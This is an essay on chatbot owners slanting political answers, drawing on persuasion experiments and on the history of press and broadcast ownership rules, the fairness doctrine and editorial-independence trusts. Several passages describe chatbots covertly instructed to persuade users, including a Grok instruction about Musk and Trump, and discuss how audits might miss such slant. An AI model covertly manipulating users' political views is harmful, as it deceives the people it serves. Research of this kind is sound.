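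The formula includes *h*, the share of users who don't already support A, because Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against each person's existing view, while an owner's would push everyone the same way and could not convert people who already agreed. If *u* is 22%, ChatGPT's weekly reach in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, and *h* is assumed to be half, a 1-point shift would change the lead by 2 × 0.22 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.22 points. In a race with a million votes, about 1,100 people would change sides, moving the lead by 2,200 votes.

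In the table, *h* stays at one half. The last row assumes that the chatbot openly argues with every user who wants help deciding how to vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 10% of Americans had used or planned to use AI for this, and the row assumes that two-thirds of them use this chatbot.

| Case | Voters affected | Shift among those not already on A's side | Lead it could erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert slant, main estimate | 22% | 1 point | 0.2 points |
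| Covert slant, top of the confidence interval | 22% | 3.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Covert slant in a chatbot that every voter uses | 100% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Open argument with everyone who wants voting advice | 6.7% | 21 points | 1.4 points |

The main estimate is close to the 0.3 points that Prat's formula gave for the leading chatbot when a quarter of voters were naive. A slant of that size would decide only very close races, but it would cost the owner almost nothing. Velez and colleagues compare the effect of covert slant to that of campaign advertising, which candidates have to pay for.

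These figures assume that changes of opinion on a policy carry over to votes for a candidate, though Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election or on a polarised issue. They also assume that the shift lasts until people vote, that chatbot users turn out at the same rate as everyone else, that no rival chatbot pushes the other way, and that nobody exposes the slant and turns voters against its beneficiary. The last row is the least realistic. If the open argument moved 4 votes in 100, roughly in line with the American candidate experiment, the figure would fall to about 0.3 points. ChatGPT's and Grok's consumer apps also refused to recommend a candidate when Convovo tried them.

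### Many topics, longer use and users who leave

No experiment described here tests a chatbot that slants its answers on many subjects at once. The nearest comparison is a study of X's feed, where an algorithm chooses posts on every subject without the user asking for them. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

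Among people who had used the chronological feed before, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all questions about policy and current events, their opinions became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. This shift is about three and a half times the covert effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment, although the two measures cover different questions. Users' party identification didn't change.

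Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after it was off. A right to turn off a slanted feed may therefore come too late for people who have already used the feed.

The experiment doesn't show that Musk ordered the slant. He owned the platform at the time, but an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought it. The results suggest that if an owner has both a social network and a chatbot, the network is the stronger tool for raising subjects users hadn't asked about.

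No experiment has lasted years, and the shorter ones give conflicting evidence about what would happen over that time. The effect of a conversation mostly fades within months, but a chatbot that someone uses every day could keep renewing it. In Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys, the covert effect didn't grow over time. But their participants had known the service for only four weeks when the arguments about basic income began. The researchers also used only a system prompt, whereas a company could train its model to persuade as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion measured in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. That is a reason to doubt the largest estimates, but an effect of a fraction of a point would be very hard to see in election results.

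The experiments also can't show how many people would abandon a chatbot they distrusted, because the researchers paid participants to stay. In Velez and colleagues' study, participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased than those in the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, but each difference was less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale. This gives some support to Zhang's argument that bad chatbots lose users to competitors, but the effect looks small. If the users who left were mainly those who disagreed with the owner, the slant would convert fewer people while reinforcing the views of those who stayed.

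### Whether notices protect users

The simplest disclosure is a label saying that AI wrote a text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect.

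Labels seem to work better on pictures than on text. In the two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A plausible reason is that a photograph loses its value as evidence once people know it is fake, while an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. The evidence on text isn't unanimous, though. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive.

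People may be influenced even more in a conversation when they know they are talking to AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. Users of ChatGPT or Grok already know they are talking to AI, so they would learn nothing new from a label.

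A warning about persuasion works much better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants just before a political conversation that companies or others can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the change in opinions by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

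*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is the closest test of owner disclosure. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT that argued for the economists' consensus. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others also read about the possible political affiliations of OpenAI's Sam Altman and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Trump or Nancy Pelosi).

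The message about training data reduced persuasion by 23%, and the version that added Altman reduced it by 28%. The margins of error overlap widely, so there is no clear evidence that the information about Altman reduced persuasion further. An honest disclosure would also give everyone the same facts, instead of showing Trump to Democrats and Pelosi to Republicans, and users who shared the owner's politics might trust the chatbot more. None of these experiments tested disclosure of an owner's business interests.

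DiGiuseppe and Robison's results also show a drawback. Their chatbot was correcting errors, and the stronger message reduced the share of people who fully reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who read that message wrote more and argued more. A warning that makes people resist a chatbot can therefore leave them with mistaken opinions as well as sound ones.

Both teams showed the notice once, immediately before a conversation. People who saw the same sentence above every answer might soon stop reading it. Noticing slant without a warning may not help much either. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of those who used a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, but their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. That comparison is weak because the groups were small and those who spotted the bias may have differed from the others in other ways.

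### Disclosure for journalists and researchers

Other kinds of disclosure can protect users who never read them. For example, a few users discovered Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, which led xAI to remove it for everyone. Journalists and researchers need details that would mean little to most users, such as the full prompt, the date of each change, and the sites the chatbot searches. They also need access to older versions of the model.

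Researchers can also find patterns that no individual user could see, because each user sees only one feed and has nothing to compare it with. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up test accounts in three states and trained each account on Democratic or Republican content. Over 27 weeks, they ran 323 experiments and collected more than 280,000 recommendations. They found systematic differences in how much partisan content the two sets of accounts received.

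Velez and colleagues argue that audits could catch covert persuasion by a chatbot, because the persuasion has to appear in its answers. Their experiment suggests this could be hard, since an auditor who didn't suspect the subject was basic income would have had to read about 30 conversations to find one that mentioned it, and then recognise a few sentences as part of a campaign. The published system prompt would have revealed the instruction immediately, though not a slant added in training.

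Experiments on users can't measure whether public exposure would deter owners from interfering, but they offer some evidence that exposure can repair the damage. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of a conversation promoting a conspiracy theory. That correction went directly to the people the chatbot had misled. A newspaper that uncovered a slanted chatbot would have to reach the chatbot's users some other way, possibly through a social network that belongs to the same owner.

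## What ownership limits and the fairness doctrine did in press and broadcasting

The chatbot experiments lasted weeks and used paid participants. Newspaper and television owners have had decades to influence real voters, and economists have measured some of the effects by studying places where an owner or a channel arrived for reasons that had little to do with local politics. The United States has also repealed most of the rules that once restrained those owners, so researchers can compare what happened with and without them.

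### When a new owner takes over

Sinclair Broadcast Group is one of the largest owners of American local television stations, and its owners are known for their conservative politics. In 2017 it bought a group of stations from Bonten Media, a smaller company. Martin and McCrain (2019) compared the acquired stations' newscasts before and after the sale with those of other stations in the same markets. These other stations served the same viewers and had the same events to cover, so if local people had become more interested in Washington, their newscasts should have changed too. The study used transcripts of more than 7 million news segments from over 700 stations.

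After Sinclair bought the stations, they gave about 25% more time to national politics, an increase of roughly three percentage points of their airtime. Coverage of local politics fell by about 10%, and the language of the newscasts moved significantly to the right. Viewers who disliked the change could have switched to a rival newscast at the same hour, but Martin and McCrain reported in *Yes, Sinclair Broadcast Group does cut local news, increase national news* that the stations lost only a very small share of their viewers.

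Cost probably explains the extra national coverage. A local story needs its own reporter and camera crew, while Sinclair can produce one national story and send it to all its stations, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant*. Saving money doesn't explain the shift to the right, since a centrally produced story could lean either way. Martin concluded that owners' preferences affect content, separately from what audiences want.

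The study covers one owner and a few months. A 2024 study by Martin, McCrain, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi looked at other station groups as well and found that new owners made large changes to the amount of local coverage, with some increasing it and others cutting it. Which company buys a station is therefore a better guide to how coverage will change than the fact that the buyer is large.

### From slanted news to votes

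The best evidence on votes comes from the spread of Fox News. Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies added the conservative channel in about 20% of American towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in towns that had Fox than in towns that didn't. After controlling for local characteristics, it also found that the towns that got Fox had not already been turning Republican, so cable companies' choice of towns is unlikely to explain the difference.

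Turning that gain into a rate of persuasion means running the earlier chatbot arithmetic backwards:

persuasion rate = gain in vote share / (share of voters reached × share of those not already on that side).

Suppose Republicans gained 0.5 points in a town where Fox reached 10% of voters, half of whom would otherwise not have voted Republican. Fox would then have persuaded 0.5 / (10 × 0.5), or 10%, of the viewers who would otherwise not have voted Republican. If Fox reached only 4% of voters, the same gain would imply a rate of 25%. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates ranged from 3% to 28% of viewers, depending on who counted as a viewer. The baseline estimate in their later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, was 4% to 8%.

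Fox was available to only about a third of households in 2000, so its national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points of the vote, or around 200,000 votes. That changed the gap between the candidates by 0.3 to 0.4 points, in an election that George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes. The change estimated above for a covertly slanted chatbot with ChatGPT's reach is somewhat smaller, at 0.2 points.

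*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) estimates Fox News's effect on voting from its channel number on cable rather than from its arrival. People watch more of a channel that comes early in the line-up, and Fox's position didn't correlate with the demographic traits that predict viewing and voting. Satellite households, which had different line-ups, didn't watch more Fox where nearby cable systems placed it early. This suggests that cable companies hadn't given Fox better positions where people already liked it. An extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched because of the channel's position.

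Their model also let viewers' opinions change over time, so people who chose a slanted channel moved towards its views and then chose it again. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing a cable news channel could swing vote shares by up to 6% or 7% in later years, which was "larger than we expected". I'd put much less weight on that figure than on the 0.3 points, and legislators should too, because it is an extrapolation from a few minutes of viewing to a country without the channel.

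The two Fox studies measure how a slanted channel affects its audience, but they don't separate the owner's influence from audience demand. Rupert Murdoch may have founded the channel to promote his politics, to serve conservatives whom other channels neglected, or both, and the effect on votes would look the same.

Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's Mediaset television channels when he first ran for election in 1994. The channels had spread across the country in the early 1980s, and some towns could receive them years before others. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) found that places with early access gave his party more support in 1994, and that the gap lasted through five elections.

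Durante and colleagues point out that Mediaset's channels carried only light entertainment before 1985, so early viewers weren't responding to slanted news. The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. People who had watched as children grew up less civic-minded and did worse on cognitive tests, which the researchers think made them more open to populist rhetoric. Older viewers seem to have stayed with the channels out of habit and watched Mediaset's newscasts when these began in the 1990s.

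### Why most newspapers follow their readers

American regulators long assumed that an outlet's viewpoint depends on its owner. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested that assumption on more than 400 daily newspapers. They scored each paper by how closely its language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Using "death tax" rather than "estate tax", for example, moved a paper's score to the right. They then used circulation figures to estimate how much readers in each area preferred like-minded news, and calculated the most profitable slant for each paper.

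Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers' actual slant was close to the most profitable one. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less. They also found little evidence that conglomerates made their newspapers more alike to save money. The unexplained variation isn't necessarily due to owners, since much of it could be measurement error or the habits of particular newsrooms.

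These results are compatible with the Sinclair study, because one owner can behave differently from the average. Most chains in the newspaper sample wanted profits, and a chain that wants profits will match each paper's politics to its town's. Sinclair's founding family controls the company through shares with extra votes, as Zuckerberg controls Meta, so it can pursue goals other than profit. It also lost little by doing so, since so few viewers left.

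Another difference is that Gentzkow and Shapiro compared papers that had mostly settled into their markets, whereas Martin and McCrain studied stations as they changed owners. An index of partisan phrases also can't detect a story that a paper never ran, such as one about its owner's other businesses. The newspaper study is good evidence that a change of owner doesn't always change an outlet's politics, but weak evidence that a determined owner couldn't change them.

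### How the fairness doctrine worked

The FCC relied on complaints to enforce the fairness doctrine and didn't monitor stations for balance itself. A complainant had to identify the station and the programme, name a controversial issue of public importance, and give reasons for believing that the station had not aired the other side anywhere in its programming. That usually meant listening to the station regularly. The FCC received thousands of complaints in some years and dismissed the great majority without asking the station to respond.

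A station that had to answer a fairness complaint could point to other programmes in which it had covered the opposing view. If it lost, it had to air that view, but it chose the speaker, format and time. The FCC could also consider violations when deciding whether to renew the station's licence.

The FCC put the personal attack rule into its regulations in 1967. If someone attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group during a discussion of a controversial issue, the station had a week to notify the target, supply a script, tape or summary of the attack, and offer a chance to reply on the air. The rule exempted newscasts and news interviews. The Supreme Court upheld these duties in 1969, in a case that arose after a radio preacher attacked the journalist Fred Cook and a small Pennsylvania station refused Cook free time to respond.

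The fairness doctrine could restrain an owner who suppressed one side. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, had promoted segregation and kept civil rights leaders off the air. Black residents and the United Church of Christ challenged its licence, and in 1969 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's renewal. The doctrine also changed what viewers heard about smoking, because from 1967 the FCC required stations that ran cigarette advertisements to broadcast antismoking messages. Cigarette consumption per person fell until 1971, when a congressional ban on the advertisements took effect and ended the stations' duty to run the replies. Consumption then rose slightly for a few years.

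Politicians also used the fairness doctrine to put pressure on hostile broadcasters. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) how Democrats under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson organised fairness complaints against right-wing radio programmes. They wanted free time to reply, but they also hoped that stations would find the programmes too expensive to carry. Cook, whose complaint reached the Supreme Court, had worked with the Democratic National Committee. The campaign could succeed without an order from the FCC, because a small station could avoid the trouble by dropping the programme.

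### Whether the doctrine reduced debate

The FCC enforced the duty to cover controversial issues only once, in 1976, when it told a West Virginia radio station to cover strip mining. So in practice, a station risked less by ignoring a controversy than by covering it.

Even a successful defence could be expensive. Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the FCC, described a television station in Spokane, Washington, that spent roughly $20,000 on lawyers and 480 hours of staff time on a complaint about its support for a local bond issue. The FCC eventually cleared the station.

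In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues and affected unpopular opinions most. It relied largely on broadcasters' accounts of programmes and editorials they had dropped. The broadcasters wanted the rule abolished, so they had reason to blame it, and in 1974 the FCC, under different leadership, had found no credible evidence of such an effect. Still, the doctrine did give broadcasters an incentive to avoid controversy, as the FCC said in 1985, and their accounts matched what the organisers of the Democratic campaign had hoped for.

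The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in August 1987, in a case about advertisements for a nuclear power plant on a station in Syracuse, New York. The agency repeated the finding that the doctrine deterred speech and added that the doctrine gave officials too much say over content. Congress had passed a bill that summer to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. The personal attack rule stayed in force until a federal court ordered its removal in 2000.

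In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the FCC's claim that the doctrine made stations avoid controversy. If it had, more radio stations should have chosen news and talk formats after repeal. The share of AM stations with those formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. FM stations also added news and talk, though from a lower base and by less.

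The timing fits their explanation, but radio was also changing in other ways. Listeners had been leaving AM for the better sound of FM, so AM stations needed something other than music. Satellites had made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh's conservative programme went national in 1988. Repeal helped such shows, because a station could carry three hours of Limbaugh without worrying about having to air a reply. But no comparable group of stations stayed under the doctrine, so it is hard to tell how much repeal mattered.

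Formats are also a poor measure of diversity. If two hundred stations replaced music with the same talk host, they would count as two hundred new sources of information but add only one voice. Hazlett and Sosa's evidence makes it unlikely that the doctrine increased political talk on radio, but it doesn't show whether listeners heard a wider range of opinions in 1995 than in 1987.

### What ownership limits achieved

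The first national limit on television ownership, set in 1941, allowed three stations per owner. The FCC raised it to five in 1944, seven in 1954 and twelve in the 1980s, when it also barred owners from reaching more than 25% of households. In 1996 Congress removed the limit on stations and raised the limit on reach to 35%, then set it at 39% in 2004. The FCC counted only half the households in a UHF station's area, because UHF signals had once been weaker. An owner with only UHF stations could reach 78% of households, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), the July draft of its order to repeal the limit.

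The FCC stopped defending the national cap as a protection for diverse viewpoints in 1984. It argued that viewers choose among the stations in their own town. If a national company buys one of five local stations, the town still has five owners, and one viewpoint has replaced another. From 2003 the cap's official purpose was to protect local stations from the national networks whose programmes they carry. In 2001, stations that the networks didn't own refused an average of 9.5 hours of prime-time network programming, compared with 6.8 hours for stations that the networks owned.

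The argument about viewpoints works only if regulators count owners and ignore what they broadcast, as the FCC does. By that measure, Sinclair could buy one station in each of a hundred towns and move all their newscasts to the right without reducing diversity in any town. Baker worried about this kind of accumulation because the hundred towns vote in the same national elections.

Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn's *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation* (2009) tracked 25 leading newspapers through five major mergers and acquisitions, using more than 1,600 editorial positions the papers took on Supreme Court cases between 1988 and 2004. After coming under the same owner, some papers moved closer together in their positions, some moved apart, and others stayed where they were.

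For decades the FCC also barred companies from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area, but it let some older combinations continue. David Pritchard examined ten of these for the FCC, comparing how each newspaper and its sister station had covered the 2000 presidential campaign. In five combinations the two outlets leaned in similar ways, and in the other five they differed. If owners routinely dictated their outlets' political slant, one would expect more of the pairs to match. But ten pairs in one campaign can't settle the matter, and the study could not show how the same outlets would have covered the campaign under separate owners.

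Broadcasters argue that bigger groups produce more news. Their lobby, the National Association of Broadcasters, reported that the number of station groups airing local news fell from 140 in November 2011 to 62 in November 2023, while hours of local news rose by 49.7%. Part of that rise came from counting more stations (1,139, up from 939), but hours per station also rose by about 23%, from 81 to 100 for the month. The figures don't show whether mergers caused the increase or how many of the hours repeated stories from sister stations. Some purchases did add local news where there was none. Scripps, another large owner, told the FCC that a Salt Lake City station had no local news when Scripps bought it and now airs 25 hours a week.

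The FCC voted to repeal the national cap on TV ownership on 6 August 2026, with two Republicans in favor and one Democrat against. Gomez (2026) argued in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, that Congress had set the 39% limit and only Congress could change it. The majority replied that Congress had merely told the agency to modify its own rule. *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that opponents have challenged the repeal in two federal appeals courts and asked for it to be put on hold.

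| US rule | Limit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National television cap | 39% of households, with UHF stations counted at half | Repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027 unless a court stops it |
| Local television | Two stations in one market | FCC votes on 17 December on allowing exceptions case by case |
| Local radio | Eight stations in the largest markets, at most five of them AM or five FM | Same vote, which would also end the separate AM and FM limits |
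| Newspaper and station in the same area | Formerly banned | FCC ended the ban in 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2021 |
| Dual network rule | ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC may not combine | FCC plans to keep it |

Under the new approach, the FCC will judge each large television deal by whether it serves the public interest (FCC, 2026). The local ownership limits would become "baselines" that a buyer could exceed with permission (McLane, *FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December*, 2026). Keys expects the FCC to approve the change in December, in a party-line vote (*FCC to eliminate radio station ownership rules in December*, 2026).

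Case-by-case review is more flexible than a cap, but it lets officials choose which owners may grow. The advocacy group Free Press told Denver7 that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wanted to help companies that President Trump sees as allies. A fixed percentage is crude, but an owner can't win an exemption by pleasing the government unless the agency grants waivers. In March 2026 the FCC granted one to Nexstar, the largest owner of local stations, so that it could buy its rival TEGNA. A federal court then blocked the merger under competition law at the request of state attorneys general. *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard arguments about that order on 17 November.

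### What the record implies for chatbots

Gentzkow and Shapiro's result is less reassuring for chatbots than for the press, even if most AI companies do follow their customers. One owner with a political mission barely affects the average across hundreds of newspapers, but would control one in five of the leading chatbots. The result also suggests that ownership limits would do little to reduce slant that customers want. Unlike a newspaper, which has to pick one political line for its whole town, a chatbot can lean left for one user and right for the next, as some models did in Timoneda's tests.

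Sinclair lost few viewers even though they could compare two newscasts on the same evening. Chatbot users have even less to compare, so a company that slants its chatbot's answers has little reason to fear losing many of them. Martin and McCrain could detect the change in coverage only because they had transcripts from before the sale and from rival stations. An equivalent study of a chatbot would need stored answers or access to the old model.

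The Fox studies suggest that small effects on individual viewers become important when a channel reaches more people and keeps them for years. Those viewers mostly knew they were watching a conservative channel, whereas a chatbot's user may mistake a slanted answer for a neutral one. Mediaset's history raises the possibility that people first come to rely on a service for reasons unrelated to politics and later give its owner political influence. Nobody has tested this with chatbots, but if it happens, an audit of political answers would start only after users had come to rely on the chatbot.

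The fairness doctrine relied on complaints from people who had heard the broadcast, so a copy of it for chatbots would fail at the first step. Chatbot conversations are private, and a person defamed in a thousand of them may never find out. The company could notify that person, as the personal attack rule required of broadcasters, only if it searched its users' conversations for attacks. A regulator would have to rely on its own tests, so it would both choose the questions and judge the answers.

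The doctrine's side effect, the avoidance of controversy, would carry over to chatbots more easily. A station that avoided controversy still had to fill the airtime, but a chatbot can decline a question in one sentence without having to supply anything else. To prevent that, a regulator would have to enforce a duty to answer. The FCC enforced the equivalent duty for broadcasters, the duty to cover issues, once in 38 years.

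Ownership limits raise fewer difficulties of this kind. The FCC's main reason for abandoning the national cap doesn't apply to chatbots, which have no local markets in which one owner replaces another. A chatbot's owner can change its answers in every town at once, and no local station can refuse to carry them.

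## Attempts to separate owner from editor in newspapers and AI companies

Ownership limits restrict how many outlets one person may hold, but the owner can still decide what each outlet publishes. A few newspapers have tried to restrict this editorial control with undertakings, committees and trusts. Governments and sellers have often asked for such safeguards when a paper was being sold, because that was when the buyer most needed their consent.

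### Promises made to buy a newspaper

Rupert Murdoch already owned the *Sun* and the *News of the World* when he agreed to buy *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981. John Biffen, the trade secretary, approved the purchase on condition that the papers' holding company had independent national directors and that Murdoch could not appoint or dismiss either editor unless a majority of those directors agreed. The Canadian Competition Policy Record lists further conditions. Only the editors or their delegates could give journalists instructions, and the editors controlled staffing and content within an annual budget. The editors could publish news and opinion that conflicted with the owner's interests, and the independent directors would settle disputes between the editors and the company.

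The company wrote these promises into its articles of association, and breaking the conditions was a criminal offence. According to a statement by Times Newspapers (1981), Harold Evans of *The Sunday Times* and the other editor were both on the committee that approved Murdoch's undertakings. Evans then moved to *The Times*. In March 1982 Murdoch asked him to resign, and about a week later he did.

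Murdoch and Evans both gave evidence about it in 2012 to the Leveson Inquiry into the British press. According to Ponsford (2012), in *Sir Harold Evans*, Murdoch said he had never tried to influence the paper's editorial line and had removed Evans because he was told of an "insurrection" among the staff. Evans said that Murdoch had broken all five of his guarantees, Press Gazette reported. He complained, among other things, that management had told him to ask for 25 redundancies and then asked the journalists for 40 without informing him.

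In 1981 Murdoch had described the independent directors as a court of appeal for the editors, according to a note published by the Leveson Inquiry. Evans didn't appeal to them. Biffen told MPs that Evans was "under no obligation to resign" if he thought he was being forced out (Hansard, 1982). In *Owners and Editors*, the former newspaper editor David Astor (1982) wondered why Evans hadn't appealed. One likely reason is that winning would have left him working for an owner who set his budget and wanted him gone.

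The safeguards worked better when Murdoch had to take a formal step that outsiders could see. Shortly before Evans left, Murdoch tried to transfer the newspapers' titles without consulting the independent directors, and he had to reverse the transfer. In December 2012 another editor of *The Times*, James Harding, told his staff that the company wanted to replace him and that he had agreed to go. The directors could not make him stay, but amid concern that the company would merge the two papers, they withheld approval from both papers' new editors, who served as acting editors for about eight months.

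The undertakings lasted only until ministers agreed to end them. News UK, Murdoch's British newspaper company, asked in 2021 to be fully released from them, according to UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022). The culture secretary agreed the next year, and the independent directors left. News UK offered to set up its own committee of at least three members to mediate disputes about independence, Press Gazette reported.

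Murdoch had meanwhile accepted a similar arrangement in the United States. In 2007 his News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Conflicts at Dow Jones*, the Bancroft family, which had controlled the company for a century, first proposed that five directors from outside News Corporation have the sole right to hire and fire the top editors. The family settled for a special committee that could only approve or veto the owner's decisions about three editors.

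Article & Journal Resources' *Meet the Editorial Committee* (2007) explains that these editors had sole power to hire and fire their subordinates and to make news decisions, within budgets that News Corporation set. Unlike the independent directors in London, the committee was a party to the contract, reproduced in News Corp's *Agreement*, and could go to court to enforce its decisions.

The agreement was tested in April 2008, when Marcus Brauchli resigned as the *Journal*'s managing editor after less than a year. Earlier that month, new managers had told him they would prefer to choose their own editor, according to Talking Biz News. The committee learned of the resignation afterwards and complained that this violated the agreement, but decided it had no practical way to "unresign" him (Poynter, 2011). It could veto dismissals, but Brauchli had reportedly accepted money to leave.

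Columbia Journalism Review's *The WSJ's Committee That Failed* argues that the committee could have acted sooner, since the owner also needed its approval to change an editor's duties or authority. The committee owed its duty to the newspaper and its readers, so Brauchli's consent didn't settle the matter. It then won amendments requiring advance notice of any step that might lead to an editor's removal. About a month after Brauchli left, the committee approved as his successor Robert Thomson, whom Murdoch had already brought in as publisher.

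### Two trusts and an unrestricted owner

The Scott Trust, a company that pays no dividends, owns *The Guardian* and exists to keep it financially and editorially independent. John Scott, whose family owned the paper, gave up his financial interest in 1936 and transferred the shares to trustees, whom the company later succeeded. The Scott Trust appoints the editor and instructs them to carry on "as heretofore". An endowment of more than £1 billion covers losses.

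In 1966 the chairman of the paper's operating company tried to merge it with *The Times*. The editor and the trust's chairman opposed the merger, and the paper stayed independent. Staff have less protection against the trust itself. In December 2024 the trust agreed to sell *The Observer*, the Sunday paper it also owned, to the much smaller Tortoise Media, although journalists at both papers had gone on strike to stop the sale.

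The Reuters Trust Principles of 1941 commit the news agency to independence and freedom from bias, and forbid any one interest, group or faction to control it. Reuters relies on a single founders share, which it gave to a separate company run by trustees when it sold shares to the public in 1984. That share can outvote all the others if anyone tries to take control.

In 2007, the Canadian company Thomson wanted to merge with Reuters. Thomson's founding family would own about 53% of the merged company, though shareholders were normally limited to 15%. The Reuters trustees let the deal through after the family's holding company promised to support the Trust Principles. The trustees' founders share therefore forced the new owner to bargain with them before taking over, but it didn't keep Reuters free of a controlling owner. The share also doesn't let the trustees run the newsroom day to day.

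Jeff Bezos accepted no comparable limit when he bought *The Washington Post* in 2013. In October 2024, eleven days before the presidential election, the publisher announced that the paper would not endorse a candidate. Editorial staff had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, and the paper's reporters wrote that Bezos had decided against endorsing. Executives from Blue Origin, his rocket company, met Donald Trump on the day of the announcement. Bezos denied that the meeting and the decision were connected, and said that endorsements made readers think newspapers were biased.

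In February 2025 Bezos announced that the opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to other publications. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned. Nobody had a legal right to overrule Bezos on either decision, but more than 250,000 readers cancelled their digital subscriptions after the first announcement. Sinclair, by contrast, had lost few viewers when it changed its newscasts without announcing a new political line.

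### What made a safeguard hold

| Outlet | Who chooses the editor | Who can dismiss the editor | Who pays | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Times*, 1981 to 2022 | Owner, with the independent directors' consent | Owner, with the same consent | Owner | The government |
| *The Wall Street Journal*, from 2007 | Owner, with the special committee's consent | Owner, with the same consent | Owner | The special committee |
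| *The Guardian* | Scott Trust | Scott Trust | Readers, advertisers and the endowment | No outside owner to sue |
| Reuters | Company management | Company management | Company | Trustees, over control of the company |
| *The Washington Post* | Owner | Owner | Owner | Nobody, over editorial orders |

The Scott Trust arrangement has lasted best because the body that chooses the editor also controls the money, and no shareholder expects a dividend. At *The Times* and the *Journal*, outsiders could veto a dismissal, but the owner still controlled the budget and could make an editor uncomfortable enough to leave. A veto over the successor was harder to get around, because the paper needed an editor. The London directors used that veto to delay Murdoch in 2013, whereas the Dow Jones committee gave up its own within weeks.

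A right to sue also works only if somebody is willing to use it. The Dow Jones committee had the right but negotiated amendments instead. In London, enforcement depended on ministers, and in 1983 the trade secretary, Norman Tebbit, told Parliament only that "so far as I am aware" Murdoch's company had complied (Hansard, 1983). In an account published by the Leveson Inquiry, Evans claimed that Margaret Thatcher had helped Murdoch's bid avoid a competition inquiry because she expected favourable coverage. If he was right, the government was a poor choice of enforcer.

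### Who could restrain a chatbot's owner

OpenAI and Anthropic have built structures that resemble newspaper trusts, though they meant them to keep dangerous technology under control, not to protect their chatbots' political answers from interference. OpenAI's structure was tested in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. After an employee revolt and pressure from investors, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*). The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it lacked the loyalty of the staff and the money to carry on without them.

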